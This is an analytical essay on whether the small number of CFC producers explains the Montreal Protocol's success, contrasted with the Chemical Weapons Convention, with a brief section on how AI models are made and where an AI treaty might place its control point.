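# The Number of Producers and the Success of the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and What It Implies for AI

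## The two treaties and why the number of producers might matter

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is the treaty under which governments agreed to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial chemicals once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents. CFCs are so stable that they reach the stratosphere intact. *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Hammitt, 2009) explains that ultraviolet light there breaks them up and frees chlorine, which converts ozone into ordinary oxygen. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Governments signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. The original terms, in *Article 2* as published by the United Nations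 Environment Programme (UNEP), were fairly mild. They froze each party's production and consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and required cuts to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The parties soon tightened these limits, and the amended text in UNEP's *Article 2A* sets both production and consumption at zero from 1996. It exempts uses that the parties agree are essential, and it let producers keep supplying developing countries, in shrinking amounts, until 2010. Those countries, which the treaty calls Article 5 countries, have their own later deadlines. The Protocol's 198 parties include every member of the United Nations.

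The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapon. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, and most states have joined it. Under *Article I* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), each party undertakes to destroy any chemical weapons it has and "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use them. Parties had declared stockpiles of 72,304 tons, all destroyed by the end of August 2024, according to UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute. That figure excludes any stockpiles kept secret. *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* (Walker, 2024), which draws on 35 years in the British Foreign Office's arms control unit, describes it as equally important to keep chemical weapons from coming back while their ingredients remain in ordinary industry. *Lessons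 from the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Standfield, 2021) mentions pesticides and ballpoint pen ink among the civilian products that could also be used in weapons. Governments were not going to ban such products, so each party instead declares its relevant plants every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to some of them.

A common explanation for the Montreal Protocol's success is that few firms made CFCs. Hammitt, comparing ozone with climate change, calls the ozone negotiations "immeasurably easier" because "the problem involved only a small number of producing firms", and adds that production was concentrated in industrialised nations. Taken strictly, this explanation implies that the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers thousands of civilian sites, should have failed. It also implies that AI may soon have too many producers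 to govern by treaty, because the number of firms and states able to build capable systems is growing.

Some writers doubt this claim. Jesse Reynolds argues in *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (Legal Planet, 2019) that what states stood to gain mattered most, although he also notes that the few firms making the harmful chemicals had the substitutes. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, DeSombre (2000) credits rules that the parties could adjust quickly, incentives for industry, and money for developing countries. It helps to define what is being counted before comparing these accounts.

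### What the number counts

A producer here means a firm that makes the controlled thing itself, whether a chemical, a chip or an AI model. A user buys or applies it. Hammitt notes that many firms used CFCs while only a few made them. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes users that ranged from small refrigeration repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers, "too diverse to coordinate their activities". Counting users would therefore have made CFCs look like a hard case, although people cite them as an easy one because there were few producers.

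A site is one physical plant or data centre. One producer may run several sites, and an inspectorate's workload depends on the number of sites, since that is where inspections take place. States negotiate treaties and take on the obligations in them (a state bound by a treaty is a party to it). The number of states can be a poor guide to the number of producers or sites. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that declared chemical activities for 2024 and another 11 that filed to report none. China and Costa Rica each have one row in that list, regardless of the size of their industries.

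How many actors a treaty has to deal with also depends on its control point, the stage of the supply chain at which it applies its limits or checks. For example, governments mean drivers to bear fuel duty, but many collect it when petrol leaves the refinery or storage depot, because a country has a few refineries and millions of drivers. The drawback is that nobody at the refinery knows whether a load of diesel will be used in a lorry or a tractor, so countries that tax farm fuel at a lower rate have to dye it and check lorries for the dye.

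The Montreal Protocol involves a similar trade-off. CFCs harm the ozone layer only when they escape into the air, not while they are sealed inside a working refrigerator. But escapes happen wherever CFCs are used. As Hammitt explains, the treaty limits production and consumption because these are easier to monitor than emissions, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A government can calculate consumption from factory output and customs records without visiting users.

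### Bargaining, incentives and monitoring

A small number of actors could help a treaty by making agreement easier to reach, giving each actor a bigger stake in it, or making cheating easier to spot. Writers who credit a treaty's success to the small number of actors often have only one of these effects in mind. For a sense of scale, Falkner counts thirteen CFC producers among the founders of the industry's joint testing programmes, while the Chemical Weapons Convention covers on the order of 5,000 civilian chemical sites.

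| | n = 12 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs to reconcile, n(n−1)/2 | 66 | 12,497,500 |
| Share of the benefit for each of n equal actors, 1/n | 8.3% | 0.02% |
| Visits per site per year, k/n, with k = 200 | 16.7 | 0.04 |

In bargaining, each of n actors can disagree with n−1 others. Counting each pair once, that gives n(n−1)/2 pairs whose positions somebody has to reconcile, a number that grows roughly with the square of n. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, political scientist Matthew Paterson says "it's easier to get 20 people to agree than 200." Twenty people form 190 pairs, and 200 people form 19,900.

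The formula overstates the difficulty, because the parties don't hold twelve million separate conversations. States form blocs, trade associations speak for firms, and a treaty can replace unanimity with a vote. DeSombre describes how two-thirds of the parties to the Montreal Protocol can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already under control, and the change binds those who voted against it. Limiting the number of negotiators also has a drawback. Paterson recalls the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change, which five countries drafted and the excluded countries then rejected as illegitimate. The negotiators are also mostly states, so there will never be 5,000 of them. Nearly every state has now joined both treaties, so the current number of parties does little to distinguish the two.

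The number of producers also affects incentives, though less obviously. Suppose that an actor gives up c by restraining itself, and that its restraint brings a total benefit b, which all n actors share equally. It gains by acting alone only if b/n is greater than c, so the total benefit must be more than 12 times the actor's loss if there are 12 actors, and more than 5,000 times if there are 5,000. Otherwise each actor does better by leaving the sacrifice to others. A treaty changes this calculation by making each actor's restraint a condition of everybody else's. But once the others have complied, an actor that can cheat undetected still gains by doing so if c is greater than b/n.

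Equal shares are a simplifying assumption that hides the importance of concentration, and a low number of producers is only a rough sign of concentration. Adil Najam, who is also quoted in GESDA's article, makes two different arguments: there were few CFC companies, and DuPont made a quarter of the world's supply, so the industry could follow once DuPont accepted a phase-out. An actor that receives a quarter of the benefit needs restraint to be worth only four times its cost, whether three other firms or three hundred divide up the rest.

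The benefit also differs between firms and states. For a firm it is mostly a share of whatever market the new rules create, while for a state it is a share of the harm avoided. Reynolds argues on Legal Planet that the main emitters of ozone-depleting chemicals, the industrialised countries at high latitudes, were also the likely victims. They therefore had a large stake in a limit, however many companies they had, and some of them began cutting before the treaty required it.

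Monitoring is the simplest of the three to calculate. If an inspectorate spreads k visits a year evenly over n sites, each site gets k/n visits a year. The OPCW has planned about 200 industry inspections a year in recent years. With that many visits, 12 sites would each be inspected about every three weeks, and 5,000 sites would each be inspected once every 25 years on average. Inspecting all 5,000 as often as the 12 would take more than 83,000 visits a year. The law-course page *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues* makes this version of the claim about CFCs, arguing that few factories could make them in the late 1980s, so governments could keep track of the quantities.

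Real inspectorates do not have to spread their visits evenly, and parties could raise the budget k. A harder problem is that n includes only the sites an inspectorate knows about, so the visit rate for a secret plant is zero whatever k is. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention seem to have understood this. According to Walker, covering every site that might serve a hidden weapons programme was neither practical nor politically achievable, so they added challenge inspections, which a party can request at any facility it suspects.

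Of the three effects, monitoring is the one that depends on the choice of control point. Negotiators cannot choose how many states exist or which of them the harm falls on, but they can choose whether their inspectors will be counting CFC factories or refrigerators. (The choice does have some effect on incentives, since it decides which businesses bear the cost and therefore which ones lobby, but it does not alter how many states share the benefit.)

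Hammitt reports estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency that conventional regulation of CFCs, with its rules for individual uses, would have needed 32 staff and cost firms $300 million a year in reporting and record-keeping, while a system of tradable permits for the firms that made or imported the chemicals needed 4 staff and cost firms $2.4 million. The smaller number of firms does not explain all of this gap, because permits also require less information than detailed rules do. Hammitt adds that illegal imports exposed the limits of the permit system's monitoring.

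### How an AI model is made

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer starts with random weights and trains the model by running it on enormous quantities of text, images or other data, measuring how far each output is from the one wanted, and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the error. For the most capable models, this takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Engineers call the amount of calculation compute and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Users typically reach the trained model over the internet, and answering one question takes a minute fraction of the compute used in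 training. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, and some developers publish theirs for everybody to download, which is known as releasing open weights. The comparison with chemicals is weakest here, because each new tonne of CFCs had to be made in a factory, whereas a second copy of a model costs almost nothing to make, although running it still takes chips. A treaty on AI could place its control point at the chip factory, the data centre, the training run or the release of the weights, and n would be different at each of them.

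## Who made CFCs and where the treaty placed its limits

A common figure for the number of CFC producers is about a dozen. This is close to Falkner's count of thirteen founders of the joint programmes that the industry set up in 1987–88 to test possible substitutes for toxicity and environmental harm. But membership of those programmes is a poor guide to who was making CFCs. It had grown to seventeen by the mid-1990s, when production was collapsing. The reporting companies' output of CFC-12 fell from 424,700 tonnes in 1987 to 82,800 in 1995, according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention. The programmes presumably attracted firms that hoped to sell the substitutes, whatever their share of the CFC market.

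### How many makers there were

Trade statistics give a better count. CFC makers sent their production figures to an accounting firm, which added them up for the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American industry's trade body. The association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 19 companies then in production, based in the United States, Canada, Western Europe, Japan and Australia. It counts DuPont and Du Pont Canada separately but includes 14 other subsidiaries and joint ventures, in countries such as Mexico, Brazil and South Africa, under their parent companies. There must have been many more sites than companies. In 1981 the 19 companies made 638,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most widely used types, or 84 per cent of an estimated world total of 759,000 tonnes.

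The figures for the other 16 per cent are mostly guesswork. Published Soviet data showed production growing by 18 per cent a year from 1968 to 1975, and the association assumed that this growth had continued. It added another 15 per cent of the Soviet figure to cover Eastern Europe and assumed that China produced none. If output in the Soviet bloc had stayed at its 1975 level, the reporting companies would have made about 93 per cent of the world total. India's two producers, Navin Fluorine and Agis Chemical Industries, made about 1,300 tonnes between them. Two Argentine companies outside the reporting group had stopped production in 1979, though DuPont still had a subsidiary in Argentina.

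The zero for China was a placeholder. In the previous year's edition, *1980 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1981), the association was still trying to estimate Chinese output and expected any correction to be minor. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a report for the US Department of Energy, named China and the Soviet Union as countries whose production was missing from the statistics.

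The reporting companies' share had apparently been higher a few years earlier. *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a study for the European Commission, put the sales of the 20 companies then reporting at 92.5 per cent of estimated world production in 1977. Nearly all of the fall to 84 per cent by 1981 comes from the assumed Soviet growth, so the fall may not have happened.

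Regional counts are smaller. Kendall and colleagues found ten CFC makers in five countries of the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, and their figures imply that they had roughly two-fifths of world sales. For the United States, McDonald lists seven producers of CFCs and halons (related chemicals that contain bromine and are used in fire extinguishers): DuPont, Allied Signal, Pennwalt, Kaiser, Racon, ICI Americas and Great Lakes. American plants made 32 per cent of the reporting companies' CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986. The list was getting shorter, since a subsidiary of the French group Elf Aquitaine had just bought Racon, and Elf was bidding for Pennwalt.

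DuPont was by far the largest of these firms. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that by the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its world share may have fallen by the time of the Montreal negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and its domestic rivals lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the 1978 American ban on most CFC sprays. MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy* reports that DuPont still made about half of American CFCs in the mid-1980s. Half of American output in 1986 would be about 16 per cent of what the reporting companies made worldwide, and DuPont's foreign plants would add to that share. CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of shipping them, so makers built plants near their large markets, and no single region supplied everyone.

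Those companies made 749,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986: 372,000 in the EEC, 238,000 in the United States and 139,000 elsewhere, including 73,000 in Japan. In 1987 the total rose to 807,000 tonnes. EEC and American output barely changed, at 376,000 and 242,000 tonnes, while output elsewhere rose 36 per cent to 189,000. So production was already spreading beyond the two largest producing regions when governments signed the Protocol that year, even without counting the Soviet Union and China.

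A dozen producers is therefore too low a figure. About twenty companies made CFCs outside the communist countries in the early 1980s, and they accounted for between 84 and 93 per cent of the world's CFC-11 and CFC-12. The higher figure weakens the argument from small numbers only slightly, because there were still far fewer producers than users. The lack of information about Soviet and Chinese production seems a bigger problem for that argument, at least where it concerns monitoring.

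### Why the limits fell on national supply

Freedman and Duncan report in the encyclopedia entry *Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs)* that about 5,000 companies in the United States made or used CFCs in 1988, with 700,000 employees at 375,000 locations. Nearly all of these companies must have been users, because there were so few American makers. The entry gives no source for the figures, and they work out to fewer than two employees per location, which suggests either a great many small repair shops or imprecise counting. They are best taken as orders of magnitude. They also exclude members of the public, who had CFCs in their refrigerators and cars. A new household refrigerator contained 0.2 to 0.3 kg of CFCs, and about nine in ten new American cars had air conditioning, which held 1.4 to 2 kg.

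Most of the damage came from these users. According to McDonald, under 2 per cent of CFCs and halons escaped during manufacture, and the rest escaped during use, testing and disposal. Since nobody could monitor emissions from so many places, the negotiators limited national supply and let each government decide which users would go without.

Countries used CFCs for different things, which was another reason to let them choose which uses to cut. In 1986, spray cans accounted for more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 consumed in the EEC. Japan's largest use was cleaning, mostly of electronic parts, with CFC-113. Canada's was refrigeration. A treaty that banned CFC sprays would have greatly affected European firms but barely affected American ones, which had largely given them up a decade earlier. Under limits on national totals, each government could start with the uses that were cheapest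 to replace. The EEC agreed with its aerosol makers on a voluntary cut of 90 per cent by the end of 1990. Canada proposed to ban most CFC sprays, food containers made with CFCs, and small halon fire extinguishers. Japan required licences for production and trade and gave tax relief to businesses that installed equipment to reduce emissions.

McDonald points out that this arrangement favoured the EEC at first. The EEC could come close to a 50 per cent cut by giving up sprays alone, while American firms would have to find substitutes for harder uses such as refrigeration and foam much sooner.

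### How a country's total was calculated

The 1987 treaty defines production as the amount of a controlled substance made, minus any amount destroyed by a method the parties have approved. Japan soon set up a committee on destruction technology, since each tonne destroyed would allow it to make another. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so consumption measures supply to the national market, whether or not anyone has used the chemical yet.

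CFCs inside finished products do not count as imports or exports. If a factory in Italy fills a refrigerator with CFC-12 and sells it to Norway, the gas still counts toward Italy's consumption. Without this rule, customs officers would have had to work out how much CFC was in every refrigerator and foam cushion that crossed a border.

Some CFCs destroy more ozone per tonne than others, so the treaty weights each by its ozone depletion potential, the damage a tonne does relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The value is 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. A government multiplies the tonnage of each substance by its value and adds the results. The treaty limits this sum, called the calculated level, rather than the amount of any one chemical.

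Suppose that in 1986 a country makes 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and exports a fifth of it. It also makes 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and imports 5,000 more.

| Thousand tonnes | CFC-12 | CFC-113 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion potential | 1.0 | 0.8 | |
| Production | 100 | 50 | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Imports | 0 | 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Exports | 20 | 0 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Consumption | 80 | 55 | 140 + 4 − 20 = 124 |

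A limit of 80 per cent would cut this country's production from 140 to 112 and its consumption from 124 to 99.2. It could meet the production limit by making 28,000 tonnes less CFC-12, by making 35,000 tonnes less CFC-113, or by making smaller cuts to both. If trade stayed the same, consumption would then be 112 + 4 − 20 = 96, which is also within its limit. But if the country lost half of its export sales and kept production at 112, consumption would rise to 106 and exceed the limit of 99.2.

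The two limits also cover different countries. Most countries made no CFCs, so a production limit alone would have left them free to buy as much as they could find. A consumption limit alone would have let producing countries keep expanding their factories for export.

The treaty puts halons in a separate group with its own total, so a country cannot offset extra halons by cutting CFCs. Halons have ozone depletion potentials of 3 to 10.

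### The 1987 limits and the room left in them

The treaty allowed some extra production alongside the freeze and the two later cuts in CFCs. The figures below are percentages of a country's own 1986 level.

| Twelve-month periods from | Consumption | Production | Production with extra allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 1989 | 100% | 100% | 110% |
| 1 July 1993 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 July 1998 | 50% | 50% | 65% |

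Countries could use the extra allowance only to supply the basic domestic needs of Article 5 countries or to take over production from another party. The treaty froze halons at the 1986 level from 1992 but did not require cuts. Countries with CFC plants already under construction or contract in September 1987 could, on certain conditions, add those plants' output to their 1986 figure.

Even the freeze required some reduction, because it returned production to the 1986 level, and the reporting companies made 7 per cent less CFC-11 and CFC-12 that year than in 1987. Later, the schedule hardly constrained them. According to the UNFCCC's figures, their output of CFC-12 in 1990 was 58 per cent of the 1986 level, three years before the treaty's original text required any cut below that level.

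Within three months of joining, each party had to send the treaty's secretariat figures for its 1986 production, imports and exports of every controlled substance, using best estimates where it had no data. After that, it had to report within nine months of the end of each year, with separate figures for amounts destroyed, exports to parties and exports to non-parties. These reports came from governments, and the article on reporting did not provide for factory inspections to check them.

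Outsiders could not check the figures either, because UNEP kept them confidential. The small number of producers, which made the data easy to collect, was probably part of the reason. Kendall and colleagues had met the same difficulty in 1978. European firms would release their production data only as a total for the whole EEC, because no country had more than two companies selling CFCs. If a country has one producer, its national total is that firm's private sales data, and if it has two, each can subtract its own output and learn the other's.

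The negotiators also expected the limits to leave some factories running well below capacity. Kendall and colleagues had warned that a European ban on most CFC sprays would push average use of plant capacity below 40 per cent, too low for factories designed to run continuously. To address this, the treaty let parties transfer production rights, which it called industrial rationalisation. If two countries each had one plant that made 20,000 tonnes in 1986, each could make 10,000 tonnes at the 50 per cent stage. If one country transferred its right to the other, one plant could make the combined 20,000 tonnes and the other could close. Each country's consumption limit would not change, so the country without a plant would import the CFCs it used.

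A party that had made less than 25,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 could transfer production rights to any other party, or receive them, as long as the two countries' combined production stayed within their combined limits and they notified the secretariat by the time of the transfer. Larger producers could still take on production from elsewhere within the extra allowance of 10 to 15 per cent. These transfers did not raise total permitted production, but they made it easier for multinational firms to concentrate output in fewer plants. To that extent, the treaty itself encouraged the small number of CFC sites.

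For the Protocol to take effect on schedule, at least eleven states or regional organisations representing at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had to ratify it. A few large consumers could therefore have stopped it. EEC countries consumed about 259,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986, perhaps 30 per cent of the world total. Without them, nearly every other significant consumer would have had to join. The United States ratified in April 1988, Japan in September and the Soviet Union in November. The EEC gave its formal approval on 16 December, the same day Britain deposited its ratification, according to the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). China and India had not joined when the treaty took effect.

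## Why the largest CFC producers came to support limits

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont and the other large producers opposed limits for the next twelve years. In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international cap. As far as the trade figures show, there were about as few producers when they opposed limits as when they accepted them, so the small number of producers cannot explain the change by itself.

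### From resistance to support

DuPont first promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, and asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont and other chemical firms spent about $3–5 million on academic studies of the question. A DuPont spokesman warned that CFC-related businesses employed more than 200,000 Americans.

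Shoppers and retail brands turned against CFC sprays faster than Congress did. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans in 1978, and CFC production for sprays soon fell by 95 per cent, according to *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Pump sprays and other propellants were already available and cheap, so the ban required little new research.

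The ban did lasting damage to American producers' margins. Their factories could make far more than they could sell, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. Most European governments declined to impose a similar ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for sprays. American firms lost a fifth of the world market, which gave them good reason to fear another rule that applied only to them.

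In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the possibility of freezing all American CFC production. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose it. Pressure for limits soon faded anyway, because much of the public thought the ban on CFC sprays had solved the problem, a recession slowed CFC sales, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent.

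Research on substitutes stopped at about the same time. DuPont had spent around $70 million on it in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner. By 1981 manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs (Dugoua 2021, *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*), and nobody would pay that much while CFCs were legal and plentiful.

The threat of regulation then returned. In 1984 the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA for failing to act on its own proposal. The settlement gave the agency until 1 December 1987 to propose CFC rules or explain why none were needed. In 1985 British scientists reported the "ozone hole", a severe thinning over Antarctica each spring that no model had predicted. "The hole changed everything," Rowland said in the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*.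 Scientists were still arguing about its cause, but the hole made further American rules look likely.

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran atmospheric models using the industry's latest production figures, which were rising again. Almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont waited for the Alliance to declare its support for international limits in September before announcing its own.

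At this point DuPont supported only a cap, not a phase-out. The American government soon went further, and by November 1986 its negotiating aims were a freeze followed by long-term cuts of perhaps 95 per cent (Reagan Library, 2024). DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. According to Greenpeace, a persistent critic of the company, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators on 4 March 1988 that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, with a target date of 2000.

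DuPont's managers said the science alone had decided the matter. The timing partly supports them, since both announcements followed new findings. But Maxwell and Briscoe show that the company had worked out the commercial consequences by 1986, and these made the science much easier to accept.

### What a worldwide limit offered DuPont

CFC-11 and CFC-12 had become bulk commodities, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The likely replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which mostly break down before reaching the stratosphere because they contain hydrogen, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. Both were harder to make than CFCs, and a commercial plant could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont expected few competitors and high margins. Forecasts put the price of substitutes at five to ten times that of CFCs.

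At such prices, a producer could sell much less and still take in more money. Suppose substitutes replace only 40 of every 100 tonnes of CFCs, because some users switch to other methods or recycle what they have. (DuPont at one stage planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of former CFC demand with HCFCs.) If the substitutes sold for five times the old CFC price, revenue would double. Profit would depend on how much more the substitutes cost to make.

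Most users could afford the increase, because CFCs were a tiny part of the cost of what they sold. A later US tax on CFCs illustrates the amounts involved. It began in 1990 at $1.37 per pound, multiplied by the chemical's ozone depletion potential, or about 90 cents for the 0.3 kg of CFC-12 in a large household refrigerator. At the 1995 rate of $5.35 per pound, the tax on that refrigerator's CFC-12 would have been about $3.50.

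A refrigerator maker had no reason to pay even a few dollars more for substitutes while its competitors could still buy CFCs. Governments had to create the market for substitutes by making CFCs scarce, and a freeze was enough to start. A manufacturer that planned to expand could no longer count on getting enough CFCs, so it had a reason to look for alternatives.

American rules alone would have created a smaller market and left foreign producers free to sell CFCs everywhere else. DeSombre argues that American firms saw domestic regulation as inevitable and preferred uniform international limits to stricter ones at home. In its position statement, DuPont called for a protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide and referred to "significant trade and economic equity questions". According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support depended on American officials' assurances that the treaty would not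 give European producers an advantage.

Existing producers could also expect a limit to bring them some extra income from CFCs themselves. When supply falls and demand does not, the price rises, and the companies still allowed to produce collect the increase. The EPA gave production quotas to existing producers in proportion to their 1986 output. Congress took back part of this windfall through the tax. DeSombre reports that by the mid-1990s the tax had tripled the American price of many ozone-depleting chemicals, which made substitutes the cheapest option for many users. Some analysts credit the tax more than the limits for the phase-out, but she doubts that Congress would have passed it without the treaty.

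### Why ICI and Atochem held out longer

The European producers still had the spray market that DuPont had lost, and the cheapest replacements for CFC propellants were hydrocarbons such as butane, which would earn CFC makers nothing extra. They also faced less pressure from their governments. Dugoua describes Britain as the most prominent European opponent of CFC rules, and no European producer seems to have faced anything like the deadline in the American lawsuit.

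European firms also distrusted DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe report that these firms feared a technical breakthrough in substitutes had prompted DuPont's change of position. By early 1987, the European industry accepted the idea of a worldwide limit, but only one high enough to let production keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

Once governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, the largest CFC producers hurried to develop substitutes. ICI committed about £50 million to finding them. Atochem began a joint research programme with the American producer Allied-Signal in March 1988. DuPont spent more than $30 million that year and over $45 million the next. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a, the main candidate for refrigeration, on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

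Falkner traces governments' later positions partly to the different substitutes the producers chose. DuPont and Atochem expanded production of HCFCs, which still harm ozone, while developing HFCs. ICI moved more decisively to HFCs and told the British government that an early switch was possible. In the early 1990s, most European governments pressed for an early end to some HCFCs, though France, where Atochem was based, did not. The United States became more cautious than most of Europe.

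The German producer Hoechst had less to lose, because CFCs brought in only about 0.5 per cent of its turnover and it was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialities. It set a target of ending CFC production by 1995 and stopped in 1994, before any other chemical company. Solvay, the only other German producer, had adopted the same target, which made it easier for the German government to argue for a rapid phase-out across Europe.

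### Did the substitutes already exist?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the switch was feasible because producers had identified several alternative chemicals by the early 1980s. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* goes further and concludes that technology opened the way for political action. It notes that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. DeSombre thinks the common belief that substitutes were ready is wrong. Her main evidence is that DuPont stopped looking for them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when international negotiations were under way.

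I think much of this disagreement is about what counts as a substitute.

 

Maxwell and Briscoe say that every candidate substitute DuPont had found by the late 1970s proved either too toxic or too costly. Chemists had known some of these molecules since the 1930s, but producers lacked proof that they were safe, a cheap way to make them in quantity, and equipment that could run on them.

GAO's evidence from the time indicates that when DuPont endorsed a cap in 1986, it could not have been sure which of its candidate substitutes for CFCs it would be able to sell. An EPA contractor reported in 1987 that chemists had made the leading candidates in the laboratory years before, but that development of most had stopped because they performed worse than CFCs and cost more. Tests for long-term toxicity were incomplete. In January 1987 DuPont told Congress that it had ruled out three candidates as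 too toxic, and by May tests of a fourth were giving worrying results. In September 1988 ICI still expected safety testing to delay its substitutes by at least five years.

The Europeans' suspicion of a secret breakthrough is harder to rule out, but Dugoua tested it by comparing American patents that mentioned any of 14 likely CFC substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and flat before 1987. After the treaty they rose by about 400 per cent relative to the comparison group, or about 135 per cent under a different statistical method. If firms had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed, before a competitor did. Instead the number of patents climbed gradually, as it would if the research were new.

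The gap between the two estimates suggests that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Twelve of the 14 chemicals come from a study that the industry began after the treaty, so the list is biased towards chemicals that firms had by then decided to pursue. Even so, the results fit DeSombre's account better than the claim that substitutes had already been developed.

Falkner focuses more on what happened after 1987. Governments had no research programmes of their own for substitutes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was possible. He argues that this gave companies a large say in how fast the limits tightened, and he objects to the idea that governments simply set limits and forced firms to invent. His best evidence is that DuPont endorsed a full phase-out in March 1988 and Hoechst in December, while the parties did not agree to one until June 1990.

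In some of Falkner's own examples, users found alternatives to CFCs without relying on the producers. The European spray industry rejected the HCFCs that producers offered and switched to hydrocarbons. Electronics firms had called CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, and chemical companies had warned that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. But AT&T and Petroferm announced a naturally derived cleaner in 1988, and other manufacturers found ways to skip the cleaning step. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The producers kept most of their influence in refrigeration, where they had long worked closely with their customers.

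DeSombre's account therefore seems the strongest for the years up to 1987, when the prospect of regulation restarted research into substitutes. Falkner's account explains more of the speed of the change after that, provided that the companies that used CFCs also get some credit. Maxwell and Briscoe explain why DuPont expected to gain from limits.

### What depended on there being few firms

Joint safety testing is the clearest case. Every company that hoped to sell HFC-134a needed the same toxicity results, and so few firms shared the cost that each could easily see who had not contributed. In January 1988 more than a dozen American, European and Japanese companies agreed to test HFC-134a and HCFC-123 together, and a smaller group took on HCFC-141b. They expected the first programme to take five to seven years.

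Such cooperation could help producers either support or oppose limits. In the 1970s, many of the same companies had jointly funded research while lobbying for delay. They began to share the cost of testing substitutes only once the treaty had created a market for them.

DuPont's size also mattered when it broke with the rest of the industry. Falkner credits it with single-handedly ending the industry's united opposition to international limits in 1986. When DuPont announced in 1988 that it would leave the CFC business, customers learned that they would lose their biggest supplier, and an EPA administrator took the announcement as a sign that alternatives were close. If a small producer had made the same announcement, its customers could have bought their CFCs elsewhere. But one firm's departure can matter even in an industry that is not concentrated. When Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in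 1975, other brands followed because alternatives were cheap and their customers cared about the issue.

The prospect of profitable replacements gave DuPont its reason to stop making CFCs. Without that prospect, the small number of producers might well have made a treaty harder to reach, because a few firms with a shared interest in CFCs could organise against limits more easily than thousands could. The effects of profit and of the number of producers are hard to separate completely, since DuPont expected high margins partly because so few companies could make the substitutes.

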